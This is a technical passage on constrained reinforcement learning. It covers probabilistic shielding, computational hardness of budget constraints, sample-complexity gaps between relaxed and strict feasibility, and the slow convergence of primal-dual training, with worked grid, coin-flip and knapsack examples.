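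When the limit is on an average or a probability, the agent needs to know more than how much of the limit it has used, because low risk on one branch can allow higher risk on another. The agent has to divide the limit between the branches. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds this division into the problem. Each state is paired with a safety level q, the highest probability of failure still allowed from there. The agent chooses an action together with a new safety level for each possible next state. The average of the new levels, weighted by the probability of each next state, must be at most q. No level may be lower than the smallest failure probability that any policy can achieve from that next state.

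On the nine-square grid, suppose the robot may fall into the pit with probability at most 0.05. Beside the ice, its level is 0.05, but stepping onto the ice requires a level of at least 0.1, so the robot cannot choose the ice with certainty. It can flip a fair coin between stepping onto the ice with level 0.1 and moving up to take the detour with level 0, because these levels average 0.05. The value of the square is then 6.93, halfway between 6.56 for the detour and 7.29 for the ice.

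Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat such a mixture as one action of the enlarged problem. This lets them prove that the enlarged problem has a deterministic, memoryless optimum, even though the matching policy on the original grid may randomise and depend on the past. If the minimum failure probabilities are exact, that optimum solves the original problem. If the designer has only upper estimates, the value approaches the optimum as the estimates improve, provided that the feasibility margin is positive. Memory can matter in their setting because they discount rewards but not the probability of failure, and with unequal discounting an optimal memoryless policy may not exist.

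Adding a budget enlarges the space the agent must learn. If the designer rounds safety levels to the nearest hundredth, nine squares become as many as 909 pairs of square and safety level, and the agent must also choose levels for the next states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that the larger state and action spaces may slow convergence.

For a budget that must hold on every run, the size depends on how many different cost totals the agent can accumulate. Whole-number costs from 0 to 10 over 100 steps give at most 1,001 totals. But if the agent can incur a cost of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on, every combination of choices gives a different total, so there are 32,768 possible totals after 15 steps. McMahan and Zhu prove bounds for their method in which computing time, memory and sample complexity all grow in proportion to the number of totals.

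### Constraints that act on each state separately

These complications disappear when a constraint only removes actions from each state. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and the Bellman equation over D(s) from the previous section gives a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. In the coin-flip example, a rule that allows no cost leaves only the safe action, so the agent has nothing to randomise over.

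Avoiding failure with certainty is a constraint of this kind. Whether an action is safe doesn't depend on how much of its budget the agent has used or on which policy it follows later. The learner in the example by Lee and colleagues kept cycling because its test of whether an action was safe did depend on the later policy. Adding the remaining budget to the state would not help, because that budget is zero at every step of every safe run.

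The coin flip remains optimal even if the expected cost must stay below 0.5 at every step, because the expectation still averages over the agent's own random choices. Under a limit on the average, mixing a safe action with one that breaks the limit can be strictly better than either action alone. Mixing gains nothing when the state includes the budget and the limit must hold whatever happens, because every action the agent might take then has to be permissible on its own. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) draws the same distinction for problems with uncertain transition probabilities.

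### What a computer can solve exactly

"Hard" means something different in "NP-hard" than in "hard constraint". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and it is separate from sample complexity because it applies here even when the transition probabilities are fully known.

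| Requirement on the policy | Finding the best policy | What is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the banned actions in each state | polynomial time | nothing |
| Limits on average cost, randomising allowed | polynomial time | nothing |
| One limit on average cost, deterministic policies only | NP-hard | getting the most reward within the limit |
| One budget that holds on every run | NP-hard | getting the most reward within the budget |
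| Two budgets that hold on every run | NP-hard | finding any policy that meets both |
| A limit on the probability of exceeding a budget | NP-hard | finding any policy that meets it |

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) credits the positive result for average costs to Altman's 1999 book. The method is linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. Its variables are the discounted visit frequencies x(s, a) from the previous section. Expected reward is Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), and expected cost is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a). One linear equation per state ensures that the agent enters the state as often as it leaves, allowing for starts and discounting. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a there.

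With a single cost limit, the agent never has to randomise in more than one state, or between more than two actions. This follows from the linear program, which has one condition per state and one per cost limit. Some optimal solution has at most as many non-zero frequencies as conditions, and every state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero frequency. A single limit therefore allows at most one extra, which is a second action in one state.

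A deterministic policy allows only one action per state to have a non-zero frequency, and linear conditions cannot express that. McMahan cites Feinberg (2000) for the proof that a single limit makes finding the best deterministic policy NP-hard. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) gives hardness proofs for finite and infinite horizons.

A budget that must hold on every run can turn the search for the best policy into a knapsack problem. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and may accept or refuse three offers in turn, with rewards of 7, 5 and 5 and costs of 6, 5 and 5. If the budget limits only the average cost, the agent does best by always accepting the first offer, which has the most reward per unit of cost, and accepting the second with probability 0.8. This uses the whole budget and earns 11 on average. If the budget must hold on every run, accepting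 the first offer leaves too little for either of the others, so the agent does best by refusing it and accepting the other two, for a total of 10. The same is true of a deterministic agent with an average limit, because nothing else in the example is random and every run therefore has the same cost. The agent can check every combination of three offers, but a hundred offers have more than 10³⁰ combinations.

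McMahan and Zhu use this correspondence to prove that a budget on every run makes the problem NP-hard even with one state and two actions. With two such budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. In the hard case, the agent must sort a list of numbers into two piles, each with a budget of half the total, so the piles must have equal sums.

Limiting the probability of even a single failure does not cause this hardness when the number of steps is fixed. A marker in the state can record whether the agent has already failed, which makes the probability of failure an expected cost that is counted only once. Linear programming can then solve the problem if the agent may randomise. The problem is hard when the limit is on the probability that many smaller costs add up to more than a budget.

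### What approximation can and cannot recover

An algorithm can avoid these barriers by accepting slightly less reward or by slightly exceeding the budget. McMahan's 2024 paper takes the first approach for deterministic policies with one constraint, either on average cost or on the cost of every run. The algorithm minimises cost subject to a required level of reward, rather than maximising reward within the budget. It rounds the rewards but keeps the costs exact, so the policy loses a little reward but stays within the budget. With two constraints, or with one limit on the probability of exceeding a budget, even finding a permissible policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this unless P = NP.

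McMahan's 2025 theorem covers several average limits with deterministic policies, limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, and mixtures of different kinds of constraint. For any ε above zero, its algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy within the original limits and exceeds each limit by at most ε. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the size of the costs is polynomially bounded. If the number of constraints grows with the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds the limits by at most ε is NP-hard.

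The algorithm can be impractical even though it runs in polynomial time. With one constraint, the proven bound on its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states and the seventh power of the number of steps, so doubling the states multiplies it by 64. More specialised methods can be much faster. On random knapsack problems, McMahan and Zhu found that their exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while an approximation that could exceed the budget by 10% took about two seconds for 100 steps.

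Exceeding a limit by ε may be harmless for fuel use but unacceptable for a physical limit. A designer can compensate by giving the algorithm a budget of d − ε, but the algorithm then guarantees only the best value for that smaller budget. If the limit applies to the average cost and the policy may randomise, the loss is usually small, because the best value varies continuously with the budget while the budget stays above the lowest achievable cost. But if the budget applies to every run, even a tiny reduction can bring the value to zero. This happens when the only rewarding action costs exactly d, since any reduction rules it out.

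*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a stronger negative result for another class of constrained problems. In these problems, finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard for some fixed error tolerances in the reward and the constraints, even if the policy may randomise. McMahan's algorithm returns policies that track a budget, so its guarantee does not extend to an agent that may use only the current state.

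## Why a guarantee of zero violations needs more data

The hardness results above apply even to an agent that knows the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them must estimate them from observed transitions, and its estimates are never exact. How many transitions it needs depends heavily on whether its final policy is allowed to exceed the limit slightly.

### Two ways to meet a limit

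Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, settled this question for discounted problems with a simulator. The learner can choose any state and action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities. The learner therefore never has to reach a state before trying an action there. It knows the rewards and the safety signal from the start and has to learn only the transition probabilities.

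They write the constraint as a minimum level of safety instead of a maximum cost. Each step earns between 0 and 1 units of safety, and the expected discounted total, V_c, must be at least b. A cost limit takes this form if each cost x becomes a safety reward of 1 − x. In these terms, the feasibility margin is

ζ = (highest V_c that any policy can reach) − b.

The margin can be at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible discounted total.

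The learner must return a policy π whose value is within ε of the best safe policy's, and there are two versions of the safety requirement:

| Requirement | Reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | V^π ≥ V\*_safe − ε | V_c^π ≥ b − ε |
| Strict feasibility | V^π ≥ V\*_safe − ε | V_c^π ≥ b |

Strict feasibility is weaker than a hard constraint because it applies to an average over runs, so single runs can still exceed the limit. The learner also has to meet either requirement only with high probability, because its sample could always be unrepresentative.

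With S states and A actions, the number of samples needed is of the order of

- SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) for relaxed feasibility
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²) for strict feasibility.

The relaxed bound is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The strict bound is larger, and Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Before their paper, the best known bounds for constrained problems were worse than the unconstrained bound under either requirement, and it was unclear whether the constraint made learning harder or the proofs were loose.

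### From a noisy estimate to a larger sample

The algorithm draws N samples for each state-action pair and estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies. It then solves the constrained problem in this estimated model, with the required safety level set slightly above or below b.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the estimated value of a policy is off by about 1/√(N(1 − γ)³) when the learner has N samples per state-action pair. To reduce this error to ε, the learner needs N = 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). Multiplying this by the number of pairs, SA, gives the relaxed bound.

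Under relaxed feasibility, the learner lowers the required level to b − 3ε/8, so the best safe policy still qualifies in the estimated model even if the model underestimates its safety by 3ε/8. The returned policy can fall short of b by up to ε: 3ε/8 from the lowered requirement, another 3ε/8 if the model overestimates that policy's safety, and ε/4 because the algorithm solves the estimated problem only approximately.

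Strict feasibility rules out this approach, so the learner tightens the constraint by raising the required level from b to b + τ. If its safety estimates are off by less than τ, with enough margin left to cover the error from solving the problem approximately, any policy that reaches b + τ in the estimated model reaches b in reality.

Tightening the constraint can reduce reward by excluding the best safe policy. That policy may only just reach b, and the model may underestimate its safety by τ, so its estimated safety can be 2τ below the raised level of b + τ. The multiplier λ is the reward lost per unit of additional safety required, so closing this gap can reduce reward by as much as 2τλ.

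The size of λ depends on the margin. If the required level rises from b to b + ζ, the optimal value can fall by at most 1/(1 − γ), since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because the curve of value against the limit is concave, its slope at b is no more than the average slope over the whole stretch, which gives

λ ≤ 1 / (ζ(1 − γ)).

The bound in the paper is about twice this, because tightening and estimation error together may use up half of the margin.

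To keep the loss 2τλ near ε, the learner can tighten by only about ε(1 − γ)ζ, and it must estimate safety to that accuracy. Putting this smaller error in place of ε in the formula for N gives

N = 1 / ((1 − γ)³ (ε(1 − γ)ζ)²) = 1 / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²).

For example, with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, λ can be as large as 10. If the learner is allowed to lose 0.1 of reward, tightening the constraint by 0.1 could reduce the reward by 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is twenty times too much. Tightening it by 0.005 reduces the reward by at most 0.1. The error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so an estimate that is twenty times as accurate takes 400 times as many samples.

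The proof must also account for the learner choosing its policy using the same samples from which it estimates that policy's value. The learner therefore tends to choose policies whose value the samples overestimate. Estimating every transition probability accurately would address this, but it would take a number of samples proportional to S²A. Vaswani and colleagues avoid the extra factor of S by adding a small random amount to each reward, which almost always leaves one clear best action in each state of the estimated model. They also restrict the multiplier to a finite grid of values. Together these steps limit how much the chosen policy can depend on the samples from any one state and action.

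### How a small error rules out the best policy

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a bandit, a problem with a single decision, here between two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1/(1 − γ) but has a safety of only b − ζ, while the second earns nothing and has a safety of b + ζ. The best safe policy chooses each with probability one half, which gives a safety of exactly b.

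With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1, the first action earns 10 and the best safe policy earns 5. The table shows what happens when the learner misjudges the second action's safety by 0.02, gets everything else right, and does not tighten the constraint.

| Estimated safety of the second action | Probability of choosing it | Reward | True safety of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| b + 0.08 (too low) | 0.556 | 4.44 | b + 0.011 |
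| b + 0.10 (correct) | 0.500 | 5.00 | b |
| b + 0.12 (too high) | 0.455 | 5.45 | b − 0.009 |

In the top row, an even split appears to have a safety of b − 0.01, so the learner rejects the best policy. It chooses the second action more often than necessary and loses 0.56 of reward, 28 times its error.

In the bottom row, the learner breaks the limit by 0.009. Relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.1 would allow this, but strict feasibility would not. Under strict feasibility, the learner must always lean towards caution because it can't tell whether it has overestimated or underestimated safety. The only way to lose less reward to caution is to measure more accurately. With a margin of ζ = 1, however, underestimating safety by the same 0.02 would lose only about 0.05 of reward.

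### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

The proof of the lower bound uses a family of problems in which one hidden action is slightly better than the rest. From a fixed start, the agent walks through branching corridors to one of S + 1 doors. Behind each door it chooses between a rewarding room and a safe room. In the rewarding room it earns a reward of 1 at every step until it drops out by chance, but its total safety falls short of b by an amount comparable to ζ. In the safe room it earns no reward, but its safety is b + ζ. The best policy therefore randomises between the two rooms, as in the bandit.

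In the basic version of the problem, the rewarding room behind door 0 keeps the agent slightly longer than the others do, so the best policy always uses door 0. In each of the SA other versions, one action in one of the other rewarding rooms keeps the agent slightly longer still.

Finding that action raises the reward earned in the room by only about ε(1 − γ)ζ, which is much less than ε when the margin is small, so a learner without a constraint could ignore it. But the longer stay also adds a little safety, which lets the agent enter the rewarding room more often and spend less time in the safe one, raising the total reward by about ε. A learner that must come within ε of the best safe policy therefore has to check each of the SA actions. Detecting a difference of roughly ε(1 − γ)ζ takes about 1/((1 − γ)³(ε(1 − γ)ζ)²) samples per action, the same N as in the upper bound.

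If small violations were allowed, the learner would not need to search. It could keep using door 0 and enter the rewarding room slightly too often, violating the limit by less than ε.

The theorem holds only for small ε and for discount factors close to 1, and the factor must be closer to 1 when there are more states. It shows that some problems need this many samples, but most practical problems may need fewer.

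### What the margin does to the numbers

Dividing the strict bound by the relaxed one gives 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). For γ = 0.9:

| Feasibility margin ζ | Accuracy needed for safety when ε = 0.1 | Samples relative to relaxed feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10,000 |

The margin can be at most 10 at this discount factor, and it reaches 10 only when b = 0. Every policy satisfies that limit, so the ratio falls to 1 only when the constraint rules out no policy. The ratio depends only on ζ(1 − γ), which is the margin as a share of its maximum. At any discount factor, a margin of 10% of the maximum multiplies the bound by 100.

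If some policy carries no risk, its expected cost is zero and the margin equals the cost budget. Halving the budget then halves the margin and quadruples the strict bound. On the nine-square grid, the detour carries no risk, so a budget of 0.05 for discounted falls gives a margin of 0.05 and a ratio of 40,000.

These ratios describe how the bounds grow. They don't predict actual sample sizes, because they omit large constants and logarithms. The proof multiplies the sample size by 72 times a logarithm and requires extra accuracy under strict feasibility. With the proof's constants included, the strict guarantee takes roughly 39 times as many samples as the relaxed one, even in the top row of the table.

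They also assume the worst possible multiplier. On the grid, values range from 0 to 10, so with a budget of 0.05 the general argument allows λ to be as large as 10/0.05 = 200. The actual multiplier is 8.1, the penalty at which the detour and the icy route tie. Given this value in advance, a learner could tolerate an error about 25 times as large and would need about 600 times fewer samples.

Other features of a problem can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) proves a bound that grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/ε². The algorithm uses the linear program from the previous section. It first identifies which visit frequencies are non-zero in an optimal solution, then keeps to that choice while adjusting to the resources that remain. The bound also contains a constant that depends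 on the problem and can be large when the best solution is hard to distinguish from the alternatives. For a fixed problem and a small enough ε, though, the bound is smaller than any that grows as 1/ε². This doesn't contradict the lower bound, whose proof uses a new and harder problem for every ε.

To decide how far to tighten the constraint, the learner has to know roughly how large the margin is. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within 20%. The learner searches for the safest policy by treating safety as the reward, and repeatedly halves its error until the estimated margin is at least nine times the error. This takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples, which is 10,000 times fewer than the main task needs when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. If the margin is zero, the procedure never stops.

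### Does the gap survive in other settings?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the analysis to problems without a discount factor, with too many states to list, with several constraints, or without a simulator. In all four settings, the bound on the data needed is larger for strict feasibility, but only some of the papers prove that the difference is unavoidable.

Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, give the most general version of the mechanism. Their method can use any algorithm for unconstrained problems to find policies, and a second component evaluates them. If each has an error of at most f, loosening the constraint gives a final policy that loses at most 4f of reward and breaks the limit by at most 6f. Tightening the constraint gives a policy that stays within the limit but can lose up to 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)) of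 reward. The factor 1/(ζ(1 − γ)) is again the bound on the multiplier, and it appears with any choice of learning algorithm.

They apply this to problems with too many states to list, in which m known features of each state and action linearly determine the rewards and transition probabilities. The number of samples then depends on m instead of SA. Strict feasibility again multiplies the bound by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). They only conjecture a matching lower bound for the strict case, so a better algorithm might still narrow the gap.

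Many control tasks have no natural discount factor, and the goal is a high long-run average reward per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces 1/(1 − γ) with two other measures of how slowly consequences unfold. H bounds how much the starting state can affect the total reward or safety collected over the long run. B bounds the expected number of steps before the agent settles into states it will keep revisiting. The relaxed bound is SA(B + H)/ε², and strict feasibility multiplies it by 1/ζ². Averages per step lie between 0 and 1, so ζ is already a fraction of its maximum, and the penalty has the same form as in the discounted case.

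Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds for the strict case. The part that involves H applies to every algorithm, but the part that involves B applies only to algorithms that draw the same number of samples from every state and action. A learner that concentrated its samples where they mattered might therefore need fewer. The upper bounds require an additional assumption about how much returns can vary, and the learner needs limits on B, H and ζ in advance.

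The gap between the proven bounds for relaxed and strict feasibility widens as the number of constraints, k, grows. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) prove bounds that grow in proportion to k under relaxed feasibility and k³ under strict feasibility. Going from one constraint to three therefore multiplies the relaxed bound by 3 and the strict bound by 27. A policy's margin is its margin on the constraint it satisfies most narrowly, and ζ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. Adding a constraint can shrink ζ but never enlarge it, which can raise the strict bound further.

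The k³ factor may come from the proof rather than from the problem itself. Buckley and colleagues do not prove a lower bound, and they note that an earlier strict bound by Bai and colleagues (2022) grows only linearly with k, although it depends more heavily on the discount factor. They attribute the extra factor of k² to their grid of multipliers, because the number of combinations of k multipliers grows exponentially with k.

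An agent without a simulator has to reach a state before it can try an action there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies such an agent in runs of L steps without discounting. The agent needs about SAL³/ε² runs under relaxed feasibility, which again matches the unconstrained lower bound, and about SAL⁵/(ζ²ε²) under strict feasibility. The lower bound for simulators also applies here, because a simulator can generate the runs an online algorithm needs, so any online algorithm that beat the bound would also beat it with a simulator.

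| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility | Is the strict bound known to be necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | yes |
| Average reward, simulator | SA(B + H)/ε² | SA(B + H)/(ζ²ε²) | yes, if sampling is equal across pairs |
| m linear features, simulator | m²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | m²/((1 − γ)⁶ζ²ε²) | conjectured |
| k constraints, simulator | kSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | k³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | no |
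| Runs of L steps, no simulator | SAL³/ε² | SAL⁵/(ζ²ε²) | yes |

The bottom row counts runs of L transitions each, while the other rows count single transitions. "Yes" again holds only in the worst case and up to constant and logarithmic factors.

### Zero violations by which policy?

All of these bounds apply to the policy that the learner returns at the end, not to the learner's behaviour during training. This distinction matters most in the online setting, where the learner trains by acting in the real environment.

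The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so that it will try them. To leave room for this error, it uses a stricter cost limit than the real one. It returns a mixture of all its training policies, which means picking one at random at the start of each run. The guarantee covers the average cost of this mixture. If one policy exceeds the real limit by 2 and another stays 2 below it, the two cancel out, so the mixture can satisfy the limit exactly even though many of its policies do not.

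The simulator algorithms in Vaswani et al. and follow-up papers also return mixtures of policies. An engineer who deployed only the last policy in the sequence would lose the guarantee.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates training into two phases. In the first, the agent collects data and may follow unsafe policies. In the second, with high probability, every policy it follows or returns satisfies the constraints. The total violation during training is then at most the length of the first phase multiplied by the largest possible violation in a single run. To avoid violations in the first phase as well, the agent needs prior knowledge, such as a policy already known to be safe.

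### When the forbidden actions are already known

The extra samples are needed to estimate expected cost precisely. If the designer instead lists the forbidden actions for each state, the learner has no expected cost to estimate, and the sample bound for unconstrained learning applies to the remaining state-action pairs. The returned policy never takes a forbidden action, however inaccurate its estimates are, so relaxed and strict feasibility are the same.

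The strict formula applies only when the feasibility margin is positive, so treating the same rule as a limit on expected cost would give a misleading answer. Avoiding violations with certainty leaves no margin, which would make the formula's result infinite.

The designer has to know the list, or at least which transitions are possible, because sampling alone can never establish that an action is perfectly safe. If an action fails 0.3% of the time, a learner that tries it 1,000 times still has about a 5% chance of seeing no failure.

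## Why training with a price on unsafe behaviour converges slowly

Sample complexity measures how much data a learner needs, but the learner also needs many rounds of optimisation to turn that data into a policy. The most common method for constrained problems adjusts the multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for unsafe behaviour, while it trains the policy. Updates to λ and updates to the policy can repeatedly undo each other.

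### A loop with two moving parts

The primal-dual method takes its name from optimisation theory, where the policy is the primal variable and λ the dual one. It repeats four steps:

1. Fix λ.
2. Improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost.
3. Measure the policy's expected cost, V_c.
4. Raise λ if the cost is above the budget d, and lower it if the cost is below.

The usual rule for the last step is

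λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c − d)),

where η is the step size. The engineer no longer has to guess the right penalty in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price, but warns that training of this kind can oscillate.

Training without a constraint is like climbing a hill. There is one quantity to increase, the expected reward, and a small enough step in the right direction increases it. The primal-dual method has no such quantity. Both of its updates act on the Lagrangian,

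L(π, λ) = V_r^π − λ(V_c^π − d),

in which V_r is the expected reward. The policy update raises L and the multiplier update lowers it, which makes the method a two-player game. Its solution is a saddle point, where neither update can make further progress alone. Until the loop gets there, every change in λ also changes the reward on which the policy trains, so a policy that was optimal in one round may be wrong in the next.

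For a fixed policy, L is linear in the price λ, so the player choosing λ minimises L by setting λ to zero if the policy is within budget and to the largest permitted value if it isn't. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) calls this response "bang-bang". For a fixed λ, some deterministic policy is always among the other player's best responses. But the solution of a constrained problem may need an intermediate price and a randomised policy.

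### Eleven unsafe rounds, then a permanent alternation

In the coin-flip problem, the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the limit on the average cost is 0.5, and the correct multiplier is 1.

Suppose the price λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.2. A deterministic policy is always 0.5 above or below the limit, so λ moves by 0.1 per round. In each round the learner finds the best policy for the current λ, which takes the risky action if λ is below 1 and the safe one if λ is above 1. Assume it takes the risky action when λ is exactly 1, where the two are tied.

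| Round | λ | Action | Cost minus limit | New λ | Share of risky rounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | risky | +0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.1 | risky | +0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 3 to 10 | 0.2 to 0.9 | risky | +0.5 | 0.3 to 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.0 | risky (tie) | +0.5 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.1 | safe | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 13 | 1.0 | risky (tie) | +0.5 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| 14 | 1.1 | safe | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.86 |

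The policy breaks the limit for 11 rounds (10 if ties go to the safe action) and then alternates between the two actions forever. A smaller step size would lengthen the initial unsafe period. It would also narrow the swings in λ, but the policy would still jump between always risky and always safe whenever λ crossed 1.

That initial phase can last far longer when harm is rare. In the earlier example of the shortcut and the detour, the shortcut crashed on 5% of runs and the correct multiplier λ was 44.2. With a budget of 0.02 crashes per run, the shortcut exceeds the budget by only 0.03, so a step size of 0.2 raises λ by 0.006 per round. The agent would take the shortcut for about 7,400 rounds before the penalty changed its choice. An engineer could choose a larger step size, but would need to know roughly how high λ has to go.

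### Why the average is better than the latest policy

The share of risky rounds approaches one half. For even T from 12 on, the share after T rounds is 0.5 + 5/T, which is 0.55 after 100 rounds and 0.505 after 1,000.

This also holds beyond the example. Each violation raises λ by η times its size, so the sum of all violations is at most the total rise in λ divided by η. If λ never exceeds U, the average violation is at most U/(ηT), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

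A similar bound holds for the average reward. The policy in round t maximises L, so it does at least as well on L as the best safe policy. Its reward therefore falls short of the best safe value by at most −λₜgₜ, where gₜ is the cost minus the limit in that round. Squaring the update rule for λ and summing over the rounds shows that these terms average at most ηG²/2, where G is the largest absolute value of gₜ. Increasing the step size η loosens this bound but tightens the bound on violations. Setting η in proportion to 1/√T balances the two, and both errors then shrink as 1/√T.

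To halve the error, the learner therefore needs four times as many rounds. With γ = 0.9, a feasibility margin of 1 and a ceiling on λ of 20, the theorem of Vaswani and colleagues guarantees an error of 0.1 after about 16 million rounds, and the learner must solve an entire unconstrained problem in each round. A typical problem may need far fewer rounds. If the margin is a tenth as large, λ can be ten times as large, and the guaranteed number of rounds increases about a hundredfold.

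These are average-iterate guarantees, which apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, rather than last-iterate guarantees, which apply to the final policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy, which takes a lot of memory if each is a neural network. Averaging the action probabilities into one policy works in a one-state problem, but not in general, because changing the probabilities in one state changes how often the agent visits the others. Combining the policies correctly requires averaging the visit frequencies instead.

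The size of the violation also depends on how it is measured. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, average the violations over all rounds, counting safe rounds as negative, and then set a negative average to zero. After 1,000 rounds of the coin-flip problem, this measure is 0.005. If safe rounds instead count as zero, so that they cannot offset unsafe ones, the average violation is 0.2525, and it never falls below 0.25 however long training lasts. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, object to this offsetting even in algorithms that guarantee an average violation of zero, because individual policies may still violate the constraint.

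### Rounding off the corner

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches. In the coin-flip problem, D(λ) is 1 − 0.5λ when λ < 1 and 0.5λ when λ > 1. Its graph is a V with its lowest point at the correct multiplier, λ = 1. The slope has magnitude 0.5 on both sides, so the updates don't slow down as λ approaches 1.

An entropy bonus rounds off this corner. It pays the agent a small extra reward, weighted by τ, for keeping its choices random. The best policy for a given λ then changes smoothly, and the probability of the risky action becomes

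p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1 and everything else as before, p is 0.80 in round 10, 0.51 in round 15 and 0.5004 in round 20. The latest policy now converges, though it stays slightly over the limit throughout.

In larger problems, the bonus pulls the policy away from the best safe one. A smaller τ reduces this error but sharpens the corner again. In the coin-flip problem with a step size of 0.2, λ overshoots when τ is below 0.05, and the updates stop converging when τ is below 0.025. High accuracy therefore requires a small τ, which in turn requires small steps, so training takes many rounds.

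Lu and colleagues tested the idea on a nearly identical problem, whose best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.3. The method of Ding and colleagues was still oscillating after 1,000 rounds. Lu and colleagues' method, which adds both the entropy bonus and a penalty on large λ, converged to the optimum with no violation.

### How far the proved rates have closed the gap

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy through many small changes to its parameters instead of solving for the best policy in each round. One version, natural policy gradient, measures the size of a change by its effect on the action probabilities. In 2020, Ding and colleagues combined it with multiplier updates and proved that the average reward shortfall and the average violation both shrink as 1/√T with the number of updates T. Reducing both to ε therefore takes about 1/ε² updates. The number of states and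 actions does not affect this rate.

Without a constraint, the same method with an entropy bonus converges much faster. Lu and colleagues restate a 2022 theorem by Cen and colleagues that the error shrinks by a constant factor with every update. With the largest permitted step size, that factor is the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, reducing the error tenfold takes 22 more updates, whereas the 1/ε² bound on the total number of updates grows a hundredfold.

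| Method | Updates for error ε | If ε shrinks tenfold | Guarantee applies to | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, entropy bonus | ln(1/ε) | 22 more (γ = 0.9) | last policy | none |
| Ding and colleagues, primal-dual | 1/ε² | 100 times | average | none |
| Accelerated dual method (2021) | 1/ε² | 100 times | last policy | coverage, nested loops |
| Regularised primal-dual (2023) | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 times | last policy | coverage, one constraint |
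| Lu and colleagues, nested | 1/ε² | 100 times | last policy | nested loops |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop | 1/ε^3.5 | about 3,200 times | last policy | accurate first policy |

The table omits constants and logarithms. All its bounds assume that the learner knows the exact values of its policies, and those in the constrained rows also assume a positive feasibility margin. When Ding and colleagues estimate the policy values from samples, their bound rises to 1/ε⁴ sampled runs.

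"Coverage" means that every state has some chance of being the first state of a run. The robot on the nine-square grid always starts in the same corner, so even that small problem lacks coverage. "Nested loops" means that the learner nearly solves an unconstrained problem before each change in λ.

*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves a rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for the problem with a fixed entropy bonus. The table gives it a slower rate because the bonus has to shrink with ε to recover the original problem, and Lu and colleagues list the resulting rate as 1/ε². The 2023 row is from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, whose method avoids nested loops but converges much more slowly.

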